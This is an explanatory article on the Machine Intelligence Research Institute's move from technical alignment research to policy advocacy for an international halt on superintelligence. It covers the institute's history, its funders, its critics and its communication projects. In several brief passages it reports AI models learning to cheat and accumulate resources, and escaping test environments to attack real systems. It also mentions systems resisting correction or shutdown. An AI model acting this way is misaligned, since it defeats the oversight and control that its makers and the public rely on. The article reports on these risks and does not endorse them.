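# MIRI's shift to public communication and policy advocacy, and how it is funded

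## What MIRI is and what it did before 2020

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tries to prevent human extinction from artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer, founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. For most of its history, its staff did technical research on how to make very capable AI safe. In 2023, MIRI made public communication and policy its top priorities. It now asks governments for an enforced international agreement to halt progress toward superintelligence (AI much more capable than any human at essentially all mental work) until someone can build it safely.

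MIRI is a 501(c)(3) public charity, a US tax status that allows limited lobbying but no support for candidates. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, joined in 2012 after a master's degree in engineering and handled much of the day-to-day management for years before taking the post in 2023. Nate Soares, a former Google and Microsoft engineer, was chief executive before him and is now president. The staff list gives Yudkowsky's title only as co-founder, but MIRI also made him chair of the board when it announced the new leadership in October 2023, on the ground that his views already had a large influence on its direction. The three men disagreed about which technical research was most promising, so the board gave each of them his own research budget.

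MIRI is small, with five leaders and 21 other staff listed on its *Team* page in late May 2026. It expected to spend about $7.1M in 2025. Much of its recent growth is in communication. MIRI (2025) counted roughly seven full-time communications employees in December 2025, including Soares and Yudkowsky. MIRI (2026) reported in its newsletter that the team had grown from five people to 13 by March 2026. On those figures, communication accounts for about half the staff. A separate technical governance team researches how rules for AI could be enforced and checked, for example by monitoring the chips that companies use to train AI systems.

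### Superintelligence, alignment and the extinction claim

MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* defines superintelligence as AI that can substantially surpass humanity in every strategically relevant activity, such as economic, scientific and military work. People outside MIRI use the word in much the same way. An October 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk, described systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", according to BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*. Nobody has built a superintelligence yet. MIRI would not be surprised if one were built in two or five years, but would be surprised if it took more than twenty.

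Alignment research is technical work on making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. It is needed because of how companies make modern AI. A person writes the instructions in an ordinary program, but developers of a neural network, the kind of system behind chatbots, set up a training process that automatically adjusts an enormous quantity of numbers until the outputs improve. No one writes down what the finished system should want or how it should reason. In an interview published by ECO as *Abrandar IA é possível com intervenção dos governos* (2026), Bourgon said that such systems are grown, not built, and that their makers understand the training process but do not really understand what comes out of it, including its values and drives. In a written statement to a US Senate forum in 2023, Bourgon described looking inside one of these systems and finding only "trillions of fractional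 numbers".

MIRI argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, the expected result is human extinction. *The Problem* (2024), MIRI's fullest statement of this case, starts from the premise that AI progress will not stop at the human level. Its main example is the board game Go. Within about a year, programs went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest, and one of them, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed every human player after three days of training that used no human games. MIRI adds that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that an AI good enough at research could improve its own design, and the improved version could then improve it further.

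Go supports the idea that machines can pass through human ability quickly in a given skill. It is weaker evidence about ability in general, because Go has fixed rules and a program can play against itself any number of times. Go also has a clear winner, while science and politics have no such clear measure of success.

MIRI expects a superintelligence to pursue goals, and Soares traces this to training. Companies train their systems on hundreds of millions of hard problems, he said in an interview for Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), and the systems learn whatever behaviour helps solve them, which can include cheating and accumulating resources. Nothing in that process ensures that the systems end up with the goals their makers intended. Even without malice, a much more capable system that does not care about people would use the world's resources for its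 own ends, and "we tend to die as a side effect", as Soares put it on the podcast Clearer Thinking.

The argument depends mostly on the step about wrong goals. If training reliably produced the goals that developers wanted, the speed and scale in MIRI's opening premise would be good news. The evidence on this step is also indirect, because the system in question does not exist. Soares points to recent incidents in which AI models escaped test environments and attacked real systems. These incidents show that developers do not fully control what training produces, but it takes a further argument to show that the same failures would persist in a far more capable system and be lethal there. MIRI's leaders accept that current systems are not the threat. Bourgon said so to the Senate forum, and Soares told Exame that today's AIs are safe because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity.

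In an October 2026 interview, Soares put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 50 per cent. IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026) labelled this a personal estimate. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern neural networks, has given widely different figures. He said he would tell a government 10 per cent over twenty years, but in April 2024 he gave his own estimate as more than 50 per cent. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, sees "zero chance". These figures are all judgements, and nobody has a method for checking them against past cases.

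MIRI objects to building superintelligence before alignment is solved, but not to superintelligence itself. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI wrote that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence. Bourgon told the Senate forum that alignment is probably solvable in principle, given a large research effort that might take several generations.

### Five strategies in twenty years

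MIRI's founders originally called it the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. According to the 2024 update, they assumed that greater intelligence entails greater morality, so a superintelligence would be benevolent by default. Yudkowsky then examined this assumption and concluded that he had been completely wrong. Around 2003, the institute turned to what it called the Friendly AI problem, now called the alignment problem.

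That change of mind was probably gradual. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an independent chronology, the institute stated its mission in tax filings for 2000–2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The chronology also dates an early version of *Creating Friendly AI* to April 2001, ten days after the institute began to accept donations. The institute was therefore already concerned with making AI friendly well before 2003, and MIRI's own "About" page says Yudkowsky's realisation came over the years 2000 to 2003.

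From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mainly worked to build a community and fields of study concerned with existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) and with good reasoning in general. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on human reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI. These gave rise to LessWrong, a community blog where readers still discuss MIRI's strategy. MIRI also co-founded the Singularity Summit, an annual conference whose topics went well beyond alignment to include robotics, brain-computer interfaces and regenerative medicine.

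In 2013 the institute took its present name and began to focus mainly on mathematics, in a programme it called Agent Foundations. MIRI thought nobody could align a powerful AI system while the basic concepts were still confused, so researchers should first work out in theory what it means for a machine to reason and choose well. One question was how a system should weigh mathematical claims that it has not yet had time to prove. Another was corrigibility, or how to design a system that lets its makers correct it or switch it off, when almost any goal gives it a reason to resist. According to *Our Team*, an older MIRI staff page, Soares was the primary author of most of this agenda. Exame counts him among the first people to use the term "AI alignment", in 2014. MIRI ran workshops that brought in researchers from other backgrounds, and it paid for groups around the world to hold their own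 under the name MIRIx. It also aimed to give the young alignment field outside MIRI a good start.

MIRI changed direction again in 2017. Investment and progress in AI had made its leaders more worried that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon, so they started new alignment projects that relied heavily on engineering. MIRI's own accounts differ on how far this work displaced the mathematics. The 2024 update calls it the primary focus of 2017–2020, while the "About" page says MIRI explored it alongside the existing programme. In December 2020, Soares wrote that the push had largely failed, and MIRI began to look for another plan.

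The shift to communication and policy in 2023 was therefore MIRI's fifth change of strategy. This history is MIRI's own account, written afterward to explain the latest change, and MIRI does not always tell it the same way. Its December 2025 fundraising appeal describes the period from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research, omitting the years it spent trying to speed AI up and building a community. The longer version deserves more trust, if only because it includes a founding goal that MIRI now regards as a serious mistake. MIRI decided on the latest change in 2023, although *Announcing* (2026), a newsletter about its new daily news channel, dates the change to 2024. Much of the hiring came after the decision. In *April 2024 Newsletter*, Stewart (2024) introduced himself as a new member of a communications team that was finishing another hiring round and expected to grow significantly.

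MIRI says that, as a matter of principle, it should drop old beliefs and strategies that turn out to be wrong. A sceptical donor could describe its record of changing course as a series of plans that did not work. MIRI partly concedes this on its "About" page, which says that "our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency". The change of 2023 differs in kind from those of 2003, 2013 and 2017, which altered what MIRI's researchers worked on but still relied on researchers to solve the problem. Even MIRI's outreach had mostly targeted people who might do relevant technical work. Since 2023 MIRI has looked to governments to act, and its intended audience is policymakers and people who can influence them.

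### Effective altruism and two funders

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, by explicitly comparing causes and projects. Many people in it rank the risk from advanced AI among the world's most important problems. That made MIRI an obvious candidate for EA funding, and also meant it would be compared with other projects.

The largest EA-aligned grantmaker is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, an unofficial reference page, describes him as the largest individual funder of AI safety research. Coefficient Giving had given MIRI over $14.7M by July 2022, according to the entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site.

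The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a grantmaking process funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. By the same date, it had given MIRI far less, nearly $900,000. Both funders support AI safety work well beyond MIRI. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), an announcement from another research nonprofit, lists both among that nonprofit's principal supporters.

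### Events from 2020 to 2026

- **December 2020.** Soares writes that the research push of 2017 "has, at this point, largely failed".
- **March 2023.** *TIME* magazine publishes an article in which Yudkowsky calls for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, the long computations that produce the most powerful AI models.
- **June 2023.** Bourgon formally becomes chief executive, after a trial that began in February, and Soares becomes president.
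- **January 2024.** MIRI explains its new strategy in public and says that policy and communication will probably rank above research.
- **May 2024.** MIRI publishes its communications strategy. In the same year it starts its technical governance programme.
- **September 2025.** Yudkowsky and Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that makes the extinction argument for general readers.
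- **December 2025.** MIRI holds its first fundraiser in six years, which it had earlier planned for 2024. Donors give $1.8M, and SFF adds a matching grant of $1.6M, payable only to the extent that other donors gave an equal sum.
- **June 2026.** In MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), the institute makes public a $10M gift from Moskovitz and $2.9M from an anonymous donor.

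## Why MIRI stopped putting technical research first

MIRI's change of direction in 2023 came from a comparison of two unlikely plans. Researchers might solve alignment before anyone built a superintelligence, or governments might agree to stop the companies from building one. In the strategy update of January 2024, Bourgon explained why MIRI now had more hope in governments. His reasons amount to an argument with four premises:

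1. MIRI's main research push, which began in 2017, had largely failed.
2. The rest of the alignment field was making progress too slowly.
3. New AI models suggested that less time remained than some people at MIRI had thought.
4. In 2023 the public and policymakers took the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected.

MIRI concluded that an international halt was the best plan left. It wrote that policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. Since MIRI already agrees that a halt is improbable, a critic has to show that research is more likely to succeed.

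Until recently, MIRI had put much more hope in alignment research, despite little progress, because the obstacles to an enforced global agreement seemed so obvious. Under its new plan, if governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI would press as a fallback for an off switch, the legal and technical capacity to stop dangerous AI development later. It thought early groundwork might be useful if a major AI disaster, short of extinction, alarmed politicians.

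### The failed research push

The work that most excited Soares after 2017 was a search for a foundation for AI other than training neural networks, on which people could build systems that they knew how to align. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he explained that this project had "largely failed" in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He did not know whether MIRI had done the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. He also thought the field had a deadline, so a project that moved too slowly should give way to one that might still finish in time.

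Outsiders cannot check this premise, because MIRI kept most of the research private. It rests on two people's judgement of their own work. Some staff still tried to rescue the project, and Soares had some hope for the theory behind it. But an organisation that depends on donations has little reason to invent a failure. Years later, in a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee speaking only personally gave a similar assessment, saying that a research push in 2020 and 2021 was the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

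Secrecy may have been part of the trouble. Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI until 2024, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that private research lacks the feedback that public research gets, and he thought this slowed it significantly. He recalled an assumption at MIRI that something would happen if the staff came up with a good enough result, but it was never clear to him what.

The failure alone does not explain why MIRI turned to governments. In its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), MIRI said it planned to look for new angles on alignment with better odds of success. The long-term possibilities it listed that month were all research strategies, such as housing a more diverse set of projects or committing to an entirely new approach. MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a plan, supporting some research on a smaller scale, and writing up its views. In late 2021, Yudkowsky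 called the situation "incredibly grim" and said he saw no way out through hard work alone.

### Whether the field was too slow

MIRI thought most alignment researchers were either working on problems other than the central one or using approaches that assumed it away. Although anyone can read the field's published work, there is no agreed measure of how much progress would be enough, so this premise also depends heavily on judgement.

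Later events give it some support. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to solve alignment within four years, but disbanded it in 2024 after both of its leaders left. MIRI's June 2024 newsletter reported that one of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get the compute it needed. His complaint was about OpenAI's priorities, so it is better evidence that companies neglect the problem than that the problem is too hard.

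Some researchers still working on alignment share MIRI's view of the state of the field but conclude that it needs far more research, with AI systems doing part of it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, his newsletter on AI research, reported that members of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team had joined with Timaeus, an alignment theory startup, to found a new nonprofit because "alignment is not on track". The nonprofit, by then renamed Resolution, argued in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that the best AI systems can now make real progress on theory. MIRI had no such systems to consider when it made its choice in 2023. If they can speed up alignment research enough, the field's slow pace so far is a weaker reason to give up on it, though the same systems could also speed up the race to superintelligence.

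Soares and Yudkowsky had another reason for doubt, which not all of their colleagues shared. They believed that humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence, and should first find ways to enhance human intelligence, for example by running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. The smarter minds that resulted could then work on alignment. In their view, a halt would provide time for that work more than for today's researchers. Several readers asked why MIRI did not fund such work itself, and the answer was that it would probably do better to encourage others.

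### How much time remained

MIRI already thought that general AI might arrive soon when OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of its staff more than they had expected. According to MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the models made some of the team more pessimistic. They now found it more plausible that, with few or no further advances in algorithms, someone could build an AI able to destroy the world.

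In the autumn of 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when general AI, as defined by the forecasting site Metaculus, would arrive. Most expected it in less than ten years, and the median answer was nine years, or about 2032. One answer of 52 years raised the mean to 14.6 years, or about 2038.

Forecasters outside MIRI now give similar dates. In May 2026, a combined forecast from Metaculus and two prediction markets, Manifold and Kalshi, put general AI at 2031, with an 80 per cent range from 2027 to 2043. It is therefore harder than it was in 2023 to argue that MIRI's staff are unusually alarmed about timing, though agreement between forecasts does not show that they are right.

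The exact date matters less to MIRI's argument because Bourgon has said that alignment might take several generations of research. If so, even the 52 years one researcher gave would be too short, and a halt would be necessary on any of the forecasts. If a good research programme could solve the problem in ten or fifteen years, the difference between 2031 and 2043 would matter a great deal.

### What surprised MIRI in 2023

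The case for new hope came from several public events. In February 2023 Yudkowsky gave a long interview to Bankless, a podcast about internet finance whose listeners had no special interest in AI safety. The interview spread widely, and the *Full Transcript* cites its popularity as the reason for posting a transcript. The reception surprised MIRI, and so did the response to Yudkowsky's *TIME* article a month later.

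The article was a reply to an open letter that asked AI developers for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yudkowsky did not sign because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite moratorium on large training runs. He also wanted governments to shut down all the large GPU clusters, which he described, as quoted by Futurism, as the computer farms where companies refine the most powerful AIs.

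Yudkowsky was explicit about enforcement in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023). The policy he hoped for included allied nuclear states being "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs. Some people in effective altruism objected strongly. One commenter on the EA Forum's copy of the article took him to be asking governments to commit in advance to military strikes, even against nuclear powers, and saw this as the kind of crazy-sounding conclusion that comes from a naive calculation of consequences.

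The article was the most viewed page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and Stewart noted that it led to worried questions at a White House press briefing. MIRI was most encouraged by the reactions of people hearing about the risk for the first time, many of which it found quite reasonable. But heavy traffic is weak evidence that readers agreed, since a call to risk nuclear war will draw readers whether or not it persuades them.

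Later in 2023, the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement with hundreds of scientists and public figures. They agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This made the risk much harder to dismiss as a fringe concern. The statement did not commit anyone to stop developing AI, and the three companies kept building more capable models.

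MIRI's last example was the Senate forum in December 2023, where Bourgon was one of sixteen guests. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened it by asking each guest for their probability that AI would lead to a doomsday scenario, while senators and their staff took notes. MIRI wrote that at the start of the year it would not have predicted this level of interest.

This is the best documented of the four premises because anyone can check that these events happened. Whether they made a halt more likely is a matter of judgement. MIRI compared the response with its own very low expectations, so even a modest one could have seemed like good news. Asking about doomsday also doesn't mean that a senator is close to voting for a treaty.

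### Dissent and objections

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research programme, disagreed in a footnote to the strategy update. She accepted that MIRI could help in the short term by pushing for regulation, but thought that in the longer term it had an advantage over others in research, and she wanted to hire more staff for experimental work. She would have presented technical evidence to scientific advisers, regulators and decision-makers inside AI companies instead of philosophical arguments to the public. She also expected more from a scientific consensus on the risks than from major regulation in the next one to three years.

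MIRI took up part of this proposal. In April 2024, Stewart announced a technical governance team, with Thiergart as one of its first two members. Its tasks included finding weaknesses in companies' safety policies and designing alternative standards. But MIRI did not adopt the proposal's order of priorities, and public communication became the larger effort.

One reader of the update objected that perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Their failure would then be weak evidence that the problem was unsolvable. The reader compared them to late nineteenth-century physicists, who spent decades looking for the ether, a substance they thought carried light, because they were sure that absolute rest existed. Progress came suddenly after Einstein dropped that assumption.

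This is a good objection to any claim that alignment research is hopeless, and it supports funding more varied research. It is weaker against MIRI's argument about time. Physicists had time to spend decades on a mistake, but MIRI's researchers expected general AI in about nine years. A breakthrough might come within that period, but a plan that depends on one is a gamble, much as MIRI already describes its own plan.

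Another commenter worried that if MIRI told the world that alignment was extremely hard, and researchers then appeared to make progress, people might stop listening to MIRI about any AI risk. This could happen even if the progress was not real, as long as most people could not tell the difference. Someone replied that MIRI should say what it believes, and that people should trust it less if it turns out to be wrong. A commenter answering for MIRI agreed, and added that its message did not depend only on the difficulty of alignment. Policymakers can easily confirm that nobody has solved the problem and that many leading researchers see a serious chance of failure, but it is much harder for them to confirm that a solution is generations away.

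That answer works as long as MIRI leads with the modest claims. Its 2025 book has the far stronger claim in its title, which leaves MIRI more exposed to the danger the commenter described. The person who answered for MIRI also conceded that they would be much less keen on government intervention without the premise that researchers will not solve alignment in time.

One critic thought MIRI was overconfident about the difficulty of alignment but still supported a pause. The critic put the chance of disaster from failed alignment at about 50 per cent and considered that more than enough to justify stopping, but worried that mistakes in a large public campaign could discredit everyone else calling for a pause.

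Another complaint was that by giving up on a solution, MIRI had discouraged young people who might have found one. A reader who had also found the decision demoralising replied that an organisation should do what it thinks will work, and should not pretend to have hope to keep others trying.

### What became of the researchers

Agent Foundations, a mathematical programme dating from 2013, outlasted the 2017 push but ended at MIRI under the new strategy. MIRI had kept the team the same size in 2021 and 2022 without trying to expand it. At the end of June 2024, Demski, Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the team left. MIRI said that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and sponsored the team, no longer expected such work to yield significant results in time. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the researchers a different focus, or keeping them as an independent group that would use MIRI's charitable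 status and raise its own funds, but decided it was better to part ways.

Some readers found this hard to reconcile with the new strategy. A halt is supposed to buy time, they argued, and a year's delay achieves little if nobody does useful alignment research during it. Rob Bensinger, who works on MIRI's communications, replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. He said its leaders did not have enough hope in Agent Foundations in particular, although he thought it good that the work existed. Another reader had drafted an open letter against the decision but changed their mind after talking to the team, deciding that the researchers would be better off in their own institution than in one that had lost hope in their work.

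Demski had spent much of the first half of 2024 on the decision process and then on grant and job applications. More than a month after leaving, he still had no funding. He asked readers to support him through Patreon, a site for small regular payments, and kept working on his main question of when an AI that can modify itself will preserve the properties that make it safe.

Two years later, much of the group came together again at Resolution, a nonprofit that thinks alignment is not on track. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Jeremy Gillen, who had also done research at MIRI, announced that he would work there with Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni, in the spirit of the old MIRI team. Resolution's $160M grant is more than twenty times what MIRI expected to spend in 2025, though $52M of it depends on how well Resolution hires and how much compute it needs.

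The new team has not rejected MIRI's reasoning. Gillen wrote that the team's work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and that he generally prioritizes delaying or stopping the race over technical research. He still sees value in continuing to build the knowledge that alignment will require. He also worried that Resolution's plan to automate research could end up making AI more capable, though his best guess was that it would not.

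MIRI said in its December 2025 appeal that it still supported "a small amount" of alignment research in-house.

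## How MIRI's public communication is meant to work

MIRI's new plan depended on persuading the major powers to halt the development of frontier AI (the most capable models). In May 2024, its communications manager explained how the staff would try to do this. Legislators usually build coalitions through compromise, and MIRI feared that compromise would make a law meant to prevent extinction too weak to work. It therefore wanted legislators to understand the danger themselves, and wrote that they would pass and enforce strong enough laws if and only if they understood that building a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, including their own children.

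Both halves of that claim are open to doubt. A senator could accept the whole argument and still vote against a halt because they expect another country to continue anyway. Legislators could also restrict AI for reasons that have nothing to do with extinction, such as protecting jobs.

### Who the message is for

MIRI's main audience is policymakers and their staff. It thought that approaching only them would be expensive and probably not enough, because some of them lack the background to check its claims and rely on advisers. So it also wanted to reach those advisers, particularly people who think carefully about risk and have worked in national security. It would have liked to reach the people whom governments formally recognise as AI experts too, but it had less hope for them. It did not expect to convince a large majority of them and did not think it had to.

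The public matters to MIRI because elected politicians want to please voters, so regulation becomes more likely as more voters ask for it. MIRI also thought it would help if its proposals were discussed, even if they were unpopular. It explained this using the Overton window, the range of policies people treat as respectable at a given time. Most of what MIRI writes for policymakers, advisers and the public is introductory.

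MIRI also kept writing for technical readers. Once persuaded, these readers were its best advocates and the hardest for a charismatic opponent to win back. They could also find MIRI's mistakes, and MIRI described its discussions with them as "putting ourselves on trial".

In the comments under the announcement, one reader praised MIRI's plain speaking but said that MIRI was wrong. He put the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20 per cent, and took several people at MIRI to put it above 80. He mainly objected that MIRI rarely predicts anything that people could check before the disaster itself, so nobody can tell whether its model of AI is any good. Someone replied that scientists can estimate the climate of 2100 without knowing the weather two months ahead. Another commenter pointed out that those scientists also make predictions for 2040 and 2070, and that an astronomer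 who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear on the way.

A defender of MIRI pointed out that Leonardo da Vinci guessed correctly that people would fly, because birds do, without foreseeing what a working aircraft would look like. This is a fair reason to think that superintelligence is possible, but a much weaker reason to think that it would kill everyone, which was the claim in dispute. For that claim, the request for earlier predictions seems reasonable.

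### Why MIRI chose bluntness

Several people had given the communications manager the opposite advice, that MIRI should be more diplomatic, stay well inside the Overton window, and build up its credibility rather than risk any of it by being weird. MIRI rejected this advice. It wrote that the advisers often seemed to take its staff for country bumpkins who did not know how the game worked, but that it had considered the options and chosen its tone deliberately.

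One reason was that many other organisations were already taking the pragmatic approach. According to MIRI, many people at those organisations agreed with it in private but expressed weaker views in public, so someone needed to speak candidly. MIRI named nobody, which makes this hard to check. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, later made a similar claim about AI companies. In his resignation post, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers express fear privately but choose their words in the press to sound sensible. His account makes MIRI's claim easier to believe, although it concerns companies rather than advocacy groups.

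The gap is smaller than it was in 2024. Andrea Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, argued that slowing down would do nothing about the threat and that governments must prohibit superintelligence worldwide. His nonprofit, ControlAI, has taken a draft bill to congressional offices of both parties. Because ControlAI makes nearly the same demand just as bluntly, MIRI can no longer justify its tone by saying that nobody else will speak this way. MIRI could reasonably answer that it wanted more people to speak this way.

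MIRI also believed, without offering evidence, that audiences are numb to politics as usual and know when someone is manipulating them, so a group that says exactly what it thinks should stand out.

MIRI thought its most important reason for being blunt was probably the size of its demand. A worldwide shutdown would be an enormous step, and MIRI thought only the full message would persuade anyone to take it. This is the best of its reasons, because a government that had only ever heard that AI needs sensible oversight would have no reason to stop it altogether. But it shows only that MIRI must state its full case at some stage. A campaigner might still get a better hearing by starting with a smaller request. MIRI does have one, the off switch, and its bluntness is mostly in how it describes the danger.

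MIRI accepted that this might lead people to discount what it said or stop inviting it in the short term, but thought it would keep a reputation for being straightforward. It also said that it was fairly new to communication and policy and was very likely making some mistakes.

### Rock and wave

MIRI divides its output into "rock" and "wave" content. Rock content, such as books, articles and the website, is meant to stay useful for years. Wave content responds to events and mostly appears on social media and in the news. MIRI expects strangers to first discover it through wave content, become convinced by rock content, and then follow more wave content that reminds them of the subject.

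By mid-2026 MIRI had enough in place to take a member of the public from first hearing about AI risk to putting pressure on policymakers, as it intended. Suppose a woman who has never thought about AI risk watches a documentary about it, *The AI Doc*, on a streaming service. She looks for more and finds the questions and answers that MIRI wrote for filmgoers who are new to the topic. These lead her to the 2025 book and then to its long online supplement. Now worried, she subscribes to MIRI's daily news podcast, so she keeps hearing about AI after she has forgotten the film. Some weeks later, MIRI uses its newsletter to ask her to contact her political representatives and urge them to support an international halt. Most real viewers will drop out along the way, and MIRI drew up the cycle partly to find out where.

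The staff found work to do almost everywhere and decided to begin with rock content, because they expected it to bring the most benefit over time. In May 2024 they were considering a new website for newcomers, a short book for general readers, and a detailed online reference for everything the book would have to leave out.

For a while this made MIRI look inactive. When a forum user called Roko asked in 2024 what MIRI was doing, a member of its communications team replied that more of the effort was going into rock projects, which MIRI would announce later. Changing direction was also a large part of why MIRI looked quieter in 2024 than in 2023. The book and the online reference came out in 2025.

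### What MIRI said it would not do

MIRI ruled out investing in protests and other grassroots campaigning, which it did not think suited its strengths, although some of its staff took part in protests as individuals. It has since become more involved. In March 2026 its newsletter advertised a march in San Francisco and said that several staff planned to attend and that Soares, MIRI's president, planned to speak. MIRI advertised another march in July. A separate group, Stop the AI Race, organised the San Francisco march, so MIRI has not broken its rule against running protests itself, but a planned speech by its president is more than private participation. The marchers' demand was milder than MIRI's own. They wanted the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to commit to pausing frontier research if every other major lab did the same.

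MIRI also decided against building demonstrations of frightening AI capabilities, because others were doing this and because it thought nobody could demonstrate the most worrying capabilities until it was too late. Its March and June 2026 newsletters list no such demonstrations among its communications projects. MIRI has had less need for them since the real escapes from test environments that Soares now cites in interviews.

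Third, MIRI chose not to build up Yudkowsky's fame. He was already short of time and energy, and MIRI wanted to find another spokesperson and invest heavily in that person. The 2025 book worked against this at first, since he gave many interviews about it, but by 2026 Soares was doing much of the speaking. The media highlights MIRI selected in June included five appearances by Soares and two by Bourgon, but none by Yudkowsky. One of Soares's appearances was a debate hosted by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. Soares was also the leader in the headline of IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings* (2026), an October article on MIRI's view of the risk.

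MIRI has shifted attention from Yudkowsky mainly to two people who were already running the institute. It was still looking for outsiders in December 2025, when its job advertisement invited any national media figure worth $500,000 a year to get in touch.

### From one book to many experiments

In 2025 the communications team worked toward a single goal, launching the book. *MIRI Comms is hiring* (MIRI, 2025) describes a plan to try many things at once in 2026. MIRI wanted to hire two to eight people within three months, including someone to build a network of journalists and online creators. It also wanted an analyst to track which messages worked and which confused people. By March the team had grown by eight.

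After two years of building up rock content, MIRI expected to spend less time producing new material and more time helping other people use what it already had. It had the impression that people were more receptive when they heard about the problem through channels they already trusted. If so, a popular video maker could do more with MIRI's arguments than MIRI could. The team also planned to respond more to the news.

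*The AI Doc*, released in American cinemas on 26 March 2026, is the clearest case of MIRI supporting someone else's work. The film follows its director, Daniel Roher, as he tries to find out whether AI will turn out well while he and his wife prepare for a baby. Two MIRI staff, including Yudkowsky, gave interviews for the film, but MIRI otherwise had no part in making it. MIRI promoted the film by asking its readers to buy tickets for the opening weekend and bring friends, because strong early sales would lead more cinemas to show it and keep it running longer. It also offered help, possibly including money, to supporters who wanted to book a whole cinema.

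The filmmakers told MIRI that they sold around 80,000 tickets in the first ten days, and that the film had already earned more than a typical documentary does in its entire run. It is not known how many of those tickets MIRI's supporters bought. MIRI said the film had not reached a critical mass, and by June it was asking readers to promote the streaming release. It has also publicised videos by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and the animation channel Rational Animations about the book's arguments, and a 16-minute fictional film, *Seat at the Table*.

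MIRI's other large project of 2026 does not fit the plan to produce less. AI StopWatch is a daily news service, and it is wave content on a scale that MIRI had not tried before. Parts of the communications team launched it in May after a month of private testing, and MIRI announced it in its June newsletter. The staff usually publish two to five posts a day, seven days a week. Each evening they collect the posts in an email digest, and a few hours later they release a podcast version of 10 to 20 minutes. One reader of the launch announcement guessed that this takes a lot of staff time.

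Mitch Howe, the former teacher who introduced the service, based it on his observation that the student most likely to speak up in class was the one who had done the reading. He thought most adults could not do the reading on AI, because news stories start from contradictory assumptions. On the same day, one article may describe AI as a threat to every job and another may call it a useless fraud. He wanted a source that he could recommend to his mother, his representative in Congress, or a journalist without inside knowledge.

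Howe had also tried to measure the confusion. Over six months he and his colleagues collected about 3,400 articles, videos and other items. He had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, list up to four unstated assumptions in each, then group each week's assumptions by theme. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's home in April, he saw a small rise in coverage that took extinction seriously, soon followed by much more coverage that called such fears dangerous or a marketing trick. Howe calls the method crude, and the results may reflect Claude's own habits in sorting the material. They are more useful as a record of what MIRI thinks is wrong with the news than as a measurement.

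StopWatch makes its point of view clear in its tagline, "Dispatches from a world racing to extinction", but it also covers jobs, robots, privacy and low-quality AI content. MIRI hopes that readers who do not yet care about extinction will come for these subjects, find its writers honest, and then listen to them about the long-term danger. Howe added that the staff are happy to supply arguments to people who have their own reasons for stopping the AI race, as long as the arguments are sound.

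This is a change from 2024, when MIRI argued that legislators would act only if they grasped the danger of extinction. A reader who opposes the race out of concern for jobs can support a halt without being convinced of that danger. MIRI has not softened its demand, but it has begun to look for allies who want a halt for other reasons. It published no subscriber figures with either announcement, so it is unclear how many such readers it has found.

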